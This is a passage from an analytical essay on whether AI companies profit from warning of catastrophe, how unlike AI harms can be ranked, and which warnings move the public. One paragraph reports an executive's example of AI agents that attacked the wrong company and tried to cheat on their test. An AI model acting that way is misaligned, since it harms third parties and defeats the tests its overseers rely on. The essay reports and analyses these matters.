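A woman who has sincerely believed for 20 years that the local tap water is dangerous might start a company that sells filters. Every news report about dirty water would then help her business, even though she held her belief before she had anything to sell. She might also be right about the water. Whether she believes the warning, whether she profits from it and whether it is correct are separate questions, and evidence about one is of little use in answering the others.

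Alexander shows that Amodei is like this woman, which refutes the idea of a deliberate trick. Seymour and Karpf can accept that and keep most of their argument. Beliefs may also affect who ends up running AI companies. Someone who thinks AI will be the most powerful technology in history has more reason than most to start an AI company, and investors who agree have more reason to fund it. The industry can therefore fill up with people who talk about AI in terms that attract investment, without anyone having to lie.

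Amodei himself has described one benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, so that those companies will copy it, and says that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This "race to the top", as he calls it, is a reasonable way to improve an industry, but it also means that a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire some of the world's most sought-after engineers. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. An outsider cannot easily work out whether the company has gained or lost overall.

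Safety research can also be commercially useful, because a chatbot that does what its users ask is safer in some ways and easier to sell. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that people who set out to prevent human extinction are in practice helping to build "a product that people will pay for".

Even the style of a warning can help market AI. Quartz counted 12 uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in an earlier essay by Amodei about AI's dangers, and thought it also read as a "positioning statement". Such a description might attract customers. But Amodei's main example in September was a set of agents that attacked the wrong company and tried to cheat on their test, and he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Those incidents make the technology look powerful, but also hard to trust with routine work such as invoicing.

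### What investors did

Many investors sold AI stocks on Monday 14 September, the first day of trading after Amodei's essay, whereas the claim about advertising implies that investors will like warnings. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell 3.4% and that SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, fell 2%. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo. In South Korea, losses at two chipmakers helped pull the main share index down 3.3%.

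These falls are evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that AI shares rise when bosses warn of catastrophe. They are weak evidence about more careful versions, because investors received several pieces of news at once. The warning that AI was dangerous came with a proposal to develop it more slowly. Nvidia sells chips to companies that are racing to train bigger models, so its shareholders would dislike a slower race even if they were pleased to hear how powerful AI was. SoftBank's shareholders had also just learned from Altman that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027. Oil prices were rising, and investors had been nervous about the price of AI shares for some time.

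A better test would use the days between Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, when the public had heard a great deal about extinction but no chief executive had yet published a plan to slow down. Even that test would miss the companies that matter most, Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither had sold shares on a stock market and so neither had a daily share price.

The plans for selling those shares are mixed evidence on whether the companies gain from fear. A company that used fear to raise its value would presumably want to list while the fear was in the news, but OpenAI postponed its sale. Anthropic's was still on schedule for the autumn, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion at about the same time. He thinks Amodei's concern is real but secondary to his commercial ambitions,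 because Amodei is not worried enough to delay going public.

Shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, which owns Google, rose that Monday. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, explains that investors had begun to separate companies that need endless spending on AI from companies that could profit by cutting it. This suggests that companies could gain from the warnings in a way unrelated to advertising. The big technology companies had been spending enormous sums because their rivals were, and a general slowdown would let them all save money.

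### The customers who sued

A lawsuit filed on 18 September rests on much the same idea. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law, which bars competitors from making certain agreements that reduce competition.

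A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster rival, but if all the leading companies slow down together, customers have no better product to switch to. They keep paying the same monthly fee for a product that improves less than it otherwise would. The plaintiffs say this makes their subscriptions worth less.

Their evidence is mostly public. They point to the replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted on the day of Amodei's essay, and to a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a worldwide effort. American courts usually require more than proof that competitors did or said similar things, and people planning an illegal deal do not normally announce it publicly. Amodei had also raised the antitrust problem himself and asked the government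 to make such talks possible, though his critics could answer that he was asking for permission to collude. No trial has tested these allegations.

The plaintiffs do not object if each company slows down by itself. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects such requests, even from a company that hopes the rules will hurt its rivals, so regulatory capture can be legal.

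The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. He accepts the companies' warning and treats it as a reason not to trust them.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

Karpf makes the most detailed case that Amodei's plan would help Anthropic. He likes several of the ideas in the abstract, but thinks they all benefit the company and expects Anthropic to revise them if they get in its way. For instance, Amodei wants governments to require outside evaluators at every leading company, and Anthropic had already promised to admit some.

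Karpf doubts that these evaluators would be much of a check. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators have the same skills as the Anthropic employees they work beside but earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, the money will come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to admit those supervisors.

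If Karpf is right about the evaluators, Anthropic would easily gain a reputation for openness, but it would not shut out rivals, who could gain the same reputation just as easily. OpenAI soon made the same promise. The rest of the plan is harder to judge, since the effect of a limit on speed depends on how the government designs it. If every company had to slow down by the same proportion, the leader would keep its lead, and Karpf says Anthropic was winning at the time. If the limit applied only to the most advanced models, companies behind the leader could catch up, and Anthropic would lose the most. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He seems to have had the first kind of limit in mind, or at least to have wanted to reassure readers who did.

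A bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress is better evidence of what the company wanted. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

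Anthropic seems to want what companies in most industries want, which is a single national law that they helped to write and can live with. It does not seem to be trying to shut out rivals. A company with that aim would ask for expensive licences and a regulator that could refuse them, and Anthropic asked for less than had already been proposed in Congress. Anthropic might reply that only a mild bill was likely to pass. But a reader who had just read Hubinger's 10% would expect the company to begin by asking for more. In November, after the backlash, Amodei did call for legislation with "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

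The companies' response to an earlier bill also counts against the claim about rivals. OpenAI opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed in 2024, although Altman had signed the statement on extinction the year before. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups had little to fear from it. Anthropic asked for amendments that softened the bill, got many of them, and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025, Brockman helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. On this evidence, companies that warn of catastrophe tend to resist strict rules when legislators propose them.

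### Companies that say there is little to fear

If a commercial motive is a reason to doubt a warning, it is also a reason to doubt reassurance. Huang said in September that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". His company's profits have soared because customers buy its chips to train AI, and its shares had just fallen because those customers might train less. Zuckerberg said that companies already had an incentive to make their models safe because they faced "significant liability" for harm. He may be right, but his company would have to obey any new rules.

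Meta also opposed the California bill, and the veto spared it the new requirements. For years, its chief AI scientist was Yann LeCun, the best-known expert to dismiss the danger of extinction. LeCun has since left to run his own company, which Alexander says is worth $3 billion. He has held his views for a long time, as Amodei has, so it would be unfair to call him insincere, but his opinion was still useful for Meta to quote.

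Executives' interests can also affect which solution they prefer. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but said that a handful of companies must not control it. Musk wanted competitors to test one another's models, because they understand the technology and have a reason to keep each other honest. Hassabis had proposed a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund. Each idea has some merit and would give the speaker's own company a say in how AI is overseen.

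### Who pays the critics?

Researchers outside the companies also need money. For many years the largest charitable funder of AI safety research was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has given hundreds of millions of dollars to such work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large round of investment in 2021, helped found the Future of Life Institute. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was then purely a nonprofit. Lennard's suspicion that the same people profit from AI and pay for AI safety is therefore partly correct.

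Work on present harms depends more on foundations such as Ford, but technology companies have paid for ethics research too. In 2019, Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for an AI ethics institute, and Amazon agreed to put up to $10 million into a fairness research programme with America's National Science Foundation. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined AI professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies, and the same was true of those who had published on ethics.

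None of this proves that anyone changed a conclusion to please a donor. Foundations usually choose people who already agree with them, much as worried investors chose Amodei. Their money then affects who can do research full time. A fund focused on extinction will lead to more papers about extinction even if every author writes what she thinks, and the same goes for a foundation focused on discrimination.

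Researchers' dependence on AI companies may affect whom they blame more than how dangerous they say AI is. *What just happened?*, an essay from a forum popular with safety researchers, complains that the AI safety community hardly criticised the leading AI companies until recently. Many of its members hoped to make AI safer by working with or inside those companies. Karpf calls AI safety "a very small world", and researchers in it may hesitate to accuse a friend's employer of negligence. This would help explain why some safety researchers speak freely about the end of humanity but say much less about who should pay damages.

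Writers depend on audiences. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*. Both books would sell less well with hedged titles. Alexander has paying subscribers, many of whom already take AI risk seriously. Jacobin sells subscriptions to socialists, who are unlikely to cancel because an article criticises billionaires.

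Readers can give some extra weight to people who have lost money or a job over their views. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Both almost certainly mean what they say, but they disagree about what the main danger is, so at least one of them is wrong about how to rank AI's harms.

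## How can harms that differ in kind be ranked?

Coxon and Gebru could settle part of their disagreement with facts about how many people each harm affects and how likely it is. But someone would still have to judge how a death compares with a wrongful arrest or a humiliating fake picture. Risk managers, charities and researchers have methods for ranking unlike harms, and all of them depend on such judgements, though these can be hard to spot.

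### Expected harm

The most common method is to multiply how bad a harm would be by how likely it is, which gives the expected harm. A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths and a certainty of 100 deaths both have an expected harm of 100 deaths. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks this way and to divide their efforts in proportion.

Consider two invented harms over the same five years:

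- Harm A moderately injures 100,000 people a year.
- Harm B has a 1% chance of killing one million people, and otherwise hurts nobody.

Harm A causes 500,000 moderate injuries. Harm B has a 1% chance of causing a million deaths, so its expected harm is 10,000 deaths. The two are equal if one death counts for as much as 50 moderate injuries, and Harm B ranks higher only if a death counts for more.

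Suppose instead that the chance of B is 0.1%. Its expected harm falls to 1,000 deaths, so B ranks higher only if one death counts for more than 500 injuries. The table shows which harm comes first under different assumptions.

| One death counts for | If B has a 1% chance | If B has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 moderate injuries | A | A |
| 400 moderate injuries | B | A |
| 1,000 moderate injuries | B | B |

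Health economists often choose such weights by counting years of healthy life. If a moderate injury takes away the equivalent of a tenth of a healthy year and a death takes away 40 years, then a death counts for 400 injuries. With that weight, the ranking depends on whether the chance of B is 1% or 0.1%, and those can be very hard to tell apart for a disaster that has never happened. Two people who agree on 1% can still rank the harms differently if one thinks a death counts for only 20 injuries.

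Some people would reject the multiplication. Harm B has a 99% chance of hurting nobody, so money spent on preventing it will most likely achieve nothing, and a cautious donor may prefer to help the people A is certain to injure. Others think a disaster that kills a million people at once is worse than a million separate deaths, because it could also destroy the society the survivors depend on.

### Where would extra effort do most good?

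A harm can be the largest without being the best place for the next dollar. Effective altruists often use a rule that asks about a problem's scale, its tractability (how much of it extra work would solve) and its neglect (how little anyone is doing about it already). The good that an extra dollar does is then the product of three numbers:

1. the good done by solving 1% of the problem
2. the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve
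3. the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the resources

The last number is why neglect matters. A million dollars doubles the budget of a field that has a million, but adds just 0.1% to the budget of one that has a billion.

The rule can reverse a ranking by expected harm. Suppose a $10 million grant could either prevent 1% of the injuries from Harm A, which is 5,000 injuries, or reduce the chance of Harm B from 1% to 0.999%, which saves 10 expected deaths. The grant should go to B only if a death counts for more than 500 injuries. Someone who counts a death as 400 injuries would rank B as the larger expected harm but should still spend the money on A. If the grant could instead reduce the chance of B to 0.9%, it would save 1,000 expected deaths, and funding work on B would be much better.

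A 2022 forecasting tournament shows that the two kinds of ranking can differ. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate large risks to humanity. Some were experts on those risks, and others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%).

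The organisers also asked the participants how they would divide money between risks. In their final answers, the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of $50 billion, assuming nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophes. But when they had an extra $10,000 to add to existing spending, they gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded. They also thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but that would apply to both sums, so it doesn't explain the difference.

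Neglect can be a misleading guide to priority, because people may be ignoring a problem for the good reason that nobody knows how to solve it. Neglect also changes quickly. Far more people work on the dangers of AI now than in 2022, so a donor shouldn't rely on the tournament's result today.

### A ranking by 272 experts

Alexander Saeri and colleagues tried to put 24 AI risks on one scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study published in June 2026. They collected ratings from 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts finished all three.

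For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who expected moderate damage but feared something worse could put 60 points on "substantial" and 10 on "catastrophic". They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would carry on as usual, and again on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. These were the five most severe risks if nothing changed:

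| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

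The order in the table means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. The margins of error are also wide. For weapons and cyberattacks, for example, the 95% interval for the chance of catastrophe runs from 15.1% to 27.5%.

The last column is an unreliable measure of tractability. Precautions lowered the estimated risk from competition by ten percentage points, which suggests that the experts thought it could be reduced. But risks that start high have further to fall, and different experts may have imagined different precautions. The researchers also did not ask how well any particular measure would work or what it would cost, so the study ranks dangers but does not show where a donor's next grant should go.

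Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%).

Overreliance and unsafe use, the category that includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came 8th among these top concerns but only 20th by severity. A critic who read only the severity ranking would think that experts considered psychological harm from chatbots a minor matter. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

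- The guide to severity covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but not psychological harm. If chatbots made a million people lonelier or more anxious, an expert would have had nowhere obvious to record it.
- Different people answered the two questions. Everyone chose top concerns, but experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, and 111 of them claimed expertise in overreliance. The others may have had recent news about chatbots in mind.
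- The category is a mixture. One expert justified a severity rating with the example of lawyers who had relied on invented cases in court, which is a long way from a suicidal teenager.
- People can be concerned about a risk for reasons other than its size. One expert chose the loss of human agency partly because it would be "highly neglected" over the next five years.

The gap in the severity guide seems the most important of these explanations, because it would keep psychological harm low in the ranking even if the experts judged well. The study's data are public, so a researcher could test the explanation about different people by checking how often the 111 specialists chose overreliance as a top concern.

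### What counts as a catastrophe?

The study's alarming percentages are chances of a catastrophe, which could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or a comparable disaster for democracy or privacy. The researchers warn that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of damage was easiest to imagine. At least one seems to have concentrated on money, writing that AI scams were already past the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. An expert who reasoned like this could give scams a very high chance of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

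Another difficulty is that specialists rated only their own fields, so few of them compared all 24 risks directly. People who study a danger know more about it, but they may have chosen it because they were already worried. If specialists in weapons tend to be gloomier than specialists in discrimination, the ranking will partly reflect their temperaments. Some of the groups were also small. Specialists in environmental harm gave it a 12% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, but only 34 people claimed expertise in it.

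Forecasters who used stricter definitions gave much lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that reused the 2022 tournament's definition and included a question about a much smaller event.

| Survey | What had to happen | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | Superforecasters 0.01%, AI experts 0.35% |
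| 2026 survey | The same | 2030 | Experts 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid |
| 2026 survey | One AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, the public 35% |

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so someone could consistently believe both the Delphi study's figures and the tournament's. But the definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The experts in the 2026 survey thought that if the smaller event happened by 2050, there was a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. That implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031 (a quarter of 62%) of any AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure, 21.5%, to dangerous capabilities alone. They could count damage that builds up over several years, which a forecaster asked about one event would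 leave out, and they may also have been more worried.

There is also some reason to doubt the low figures from 2022. When the institute later checked the tournament's short-term predictions, it found that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). Someone who expects AI to improve slowly has less reason to fear it. In the 2026 survey, the experts' estimate for 2030 was about 12 times higher assuming rapid progress than assuming slow progress.

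Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.01% by 800 million deaths gives 80,000 expected deaths by 2030, while the experts' 0.35% gives 2.8 million. Even the lower total fits Price's argument that a disaster this large is worth investigating when it is unlikely. However, the higher total is 35 times the lower one, so the choice between them could change where most other harms rank.

### What incident databases count

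Harms that have already happened should be easier to rank, because we can count them. Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of these databases and identified 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 in which an AI system contributed to harm.

Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. Reports of malicious use, such as scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, but reports of discrimination and of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025.

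Critics would be wrong to rank harms by these figures, which would put scams at the top and discrimination lower than before. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media attention. Journalists cover only some incidents, and only some of their stories reach the database. Discrimination may have become less common in 2025, or journalists may just have covered it less because it was no longer new.

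Entries also differ in size. The AI Incident Database combines all the reports about an event into one entry. In October 2025 it had 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). A single robocall and an episode like Grok's, with at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, can therefore each count as one incident.

Slow harms may never appear in incident databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot or gradual emotional damage rarely leads to an event that anyone could report. The databases capture lawsuits and arrests much better. None of the records contains a child's own account, because every record came through someone else, such as a journalist or a lawyer.

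Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count of incidents mixes together how readily people report a harm, how many people use the technology, and how often each use causes harm. They tried to separate these for American users who talked to chatbots about suicide or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
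| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of conversations that went wrong | 60% | 33% |

The sixfold rise in database entries overstates how much the problem grew, because only half of the 12 entries in 2025 were about individual people. The rest were safety tests or general news stories. On these estimates, the number of bad conversations grew by about two-thirds while each conversation became much less likely to go wrong. A critic who ranks harms by total size should care most about the growth, while the falling share matters more to someone who wants to know whether the companies' fixes are working.

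The totals are probably too high, because Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's results for a set of especially difficult conversations and applied them to ordinary ones and to other companies' chatbots. The trend is more reliable than the totals but still uncertain. Their model gave a 59% chance that chatbots had become safer per conversation while more people used them in this way, and a 10% chance that both use and danger had grown. The remaining 32% of cases were inconclusive.

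They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because criminals do not report how many people they have tried to cheat. For sexual deepfakes, which are now common, they recommend surveying the population instead of counting incidents. Incident counts cannot measure the risk of human extinction, because the count is zero whether the risk is 10% or nothing.

### Objections to a single scale

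Better data would help with all of this, but some people think measuring all harms on one scale is wrong in principle. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man trapped under electrical equipment at a television station, suffering painful shocks. To free him, the staff would have to interrupt a World Cup match that a huge audience is watching. Most people think the staff should free him however many viewers there are, but if we add up the viewers' small disappointments, a large enough audience will outweigh his pain.

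People who think in terms of rights do not believe that a city can make up for a wrongful arrest by saving each of its other residents a few minutes. The severity guide in the Delphi study shows how a scale can leave out such a case. Its lowest level for human rights covers "minor inconveniences", and the next requires thousands of victims. A man who spends a month in jail because of faulty face recognition fits neither level.

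However, rights do not remove the need to choose. A regulator with ten investigators may receive complaints about a thousand serious violations and have to decide which to investigate first. Rights are less useful for making that decision than for deciding what nobody may do to a person, whatever the benefits to others.

A total also leaves out who suffers. Two harms of equal size seem different if one falls on people who chose to use a product and enjoy it, and the other on people who never used it. The Delphi experts rated users and members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but only minimally or moderately responsible for dealing with most of them. They rated the companies that provide computing power and data as minimally vulnerable to most risks. An economist can account for some of this by giving more weight to harms that fall on poor or powerless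 people, but someone has to choose the weights.

Another reason to rank harms with equal totals differently is that some can't be reversed. A welfare office that discovers its software has been underpaying people can repay them and correct the error. But no one can bring back a person who has died, and a woman may never be able to remove every copy of a fake nude picture of her from the internet. So it may make sense to deal with an irreversible harm first even when its expected total is slightly smaller.

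Extinction is the extreme case, and its rank depends on whom we count. If only people alive today matter, extinction means about eight billion deaths. If the people who would otherwise have been born also matter, the loss may be thousands of times greater, and extinction will rank first at almost any probability. Whom to count is a moral question, so it can't be answered by surveying AI experts.

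The remaining objection is about who chooses the weights. The Delphi study placed permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths, though its researchers admit that 100 million might be closer. They also raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion after six people tested the survey. Both decisions were reasonable, but different ones could easily have changed the ranking. Of the experts who gave their region, 79% were from Europe or North America and two people were from Africa. The researchers looked for people with professional experience of AI risk and did not seek out people whom AI had harmed.

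How harms are ranked can depend heavily on who judges them, as American companies' reports to investors show. Companies have to disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the reports that the companies involved had filed before and after. The companies mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for 2% of those involving damage to society, such as disinformation or the concentration of power.

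Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not about the type involved when changes to its search engine cut visits to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Its reports to investors exist to protect them, so the omission does not mean that Alphabet broke any rule. But anyone who used the reports as a list of AI's most important harms would conclude that damage to the press hardly mattered.

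These are good reasons not to trust a ranking that hides its weights, but refusing to rank does not avoid the problem. A foundation that divides its money equally between 24 risks has decided that they all deserve the same amount, which is implausible for risks as different as weapons and unequal performance across groups. A better approach is to try a range of weights and probabilities and see which conclusions hold across them. In the earlier example, Harm A comes first for anyone who counts a death as fewer than 50 injuries, and Harm B for anyone who counts it as more than 500, whether the probability is 1% or 0.1%. The probability affects the ranking only for people whose weights fall between those numbers.

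Governments can also set some minimum protections first, then divide the remaining money according to expected harm. For example, a government could guarantee that anyone who finds a sexual deepfake of themselves can have it removed within two days, then spend the rest of its budget where it expects to prevent the most harm. It would still have to choose between the two harms if the guarantee became so expensive that no money was left to prepare for a cyberattack on hospitals.

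## Which descriptions of AI harm move the public, and should critics use them?

A critic who has decided which harm is worst still has to decide which to talk about first. Legislators tend to act on worries that voters share, so it matters which descriptions move the public. Researchers have tested several descriptions, some by comparing messages and others by looking for changes of opinion, but none checked whether anyone later signed a petition or voted differently.

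### Eighteen messages

The Seismic Foundation, a group that tries to raise public concern about AI, ran the most direct comparison. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

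The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking them to pick the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. On average, each person saw each message about three times, alongside different alternatives. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most compelling and rarely as the least. Ratings from 1 to 10 would have made the messages harder to tell apart, because people could have given them all a 9.

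Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. The three messages about children did about equally well. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning people picked the other two as the best about as often as the worst. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can lower a theme's average a lot, so different warnings about extinction might have scored better.

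The result also varied more between groups than the paper's summary suggests. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why extinction performed poorly. They propose that people avoid reminders of their own death, that people underestimate exponential growth and so find a story about AI rapidly improving itself unrealistic, and that people engage more with things that relate to their own lives. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, illustrates the last point. He told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down his local interstate day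 and night, and that his greatest worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own. The three explanations are plausible, but they come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested them on AI.

### Would people act on the message they chose?

The survey shows only which messages people preferred to the others. Everyone had to choose a most compelling and a least compelling message, including people who would sign every petition and people who would sign none.

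The message that most people prefer in a survey may not be the one that recruits the most campaigners. Suppose that 70 people out of 100 prefer a message about jobs but do nothing about it, while five prefer a message about extinction and all join a campaign. This is plausible, since Trippenbach and colleagues say that people like them first acted because of warnings of mortal danger.

People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. This adds to the doubt, because a message can be compelling without giving people a reason to contact a representative.

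Search data are a little closer to behaviour. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and Britain's AI summit. They rose in late August 2025, when news of Adam Raine's death also led to a surge in searches for "AI suicide". But searching takes little effort, and a week of heavy news coverage can raise interest in almost anything.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who accept that AI could cause human extinction and want rules that would help prevent it, so they had no reason to make the danger look unimportant. However, they think leading with everyday harms is a better way to get those rules. They already favoured that approach before they ran the test, and they wrote all the messages. It would be useful to repeat the test with extinction warnings written by people who think those warnings work.

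Making a danger feel personal may also do less to change people's views on policy than campaigners hope. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a story with an AI system about how an event would affect their own lives. The event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding in one experiment, and a cyberattack on satellites in the other. Both stories made the problem feel closer than an expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Support for the related policy rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but 0.16 for science funding. Compared with people who wrote about something unrelated, the effect for science funding was not clearly different from zero.

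### An evening at Harvard

Warnings about extinction can persuade an audience that has time to consider them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 by Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about superintelligence. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and the audience also asked questions. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

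The median exaggerates how much people changed their minds. Respondents chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the study used the midpoint of each. The median answer moved up one range, which counts as 20 points, but the mean rose only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

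Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, though we can't learn much about experts from ten people.

The audience had chosen to hear a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Before he spoke, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a poll that year. About half of the roughly 180 people who attended did not complete both surveys.

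The study also had no control group, so we don't know how the answers would have changed if people had heard a talk about chatbots and children, or no talk at all. It didn't measure whether the change lasted, either. The surveys were anonymous, but some people may still have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to the speaker for an hour. Soares was one of the study's two authors.

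None of this contradicts the Seismic test, because someone could find a one-sentence warning about extinction unconvincing and still change her mind after an hour of argument. Most campaigns get a few seconds of a stranger's attention, so the Seismic test is the better guide for a poster. The Harvard event is more relevant to a public lecture.

### Does human-like language change what people think?

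Critics who object to phrases such as "the AI decided" assume that the wording affects readers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes opinions. Their results cover 815 Americans who answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI.

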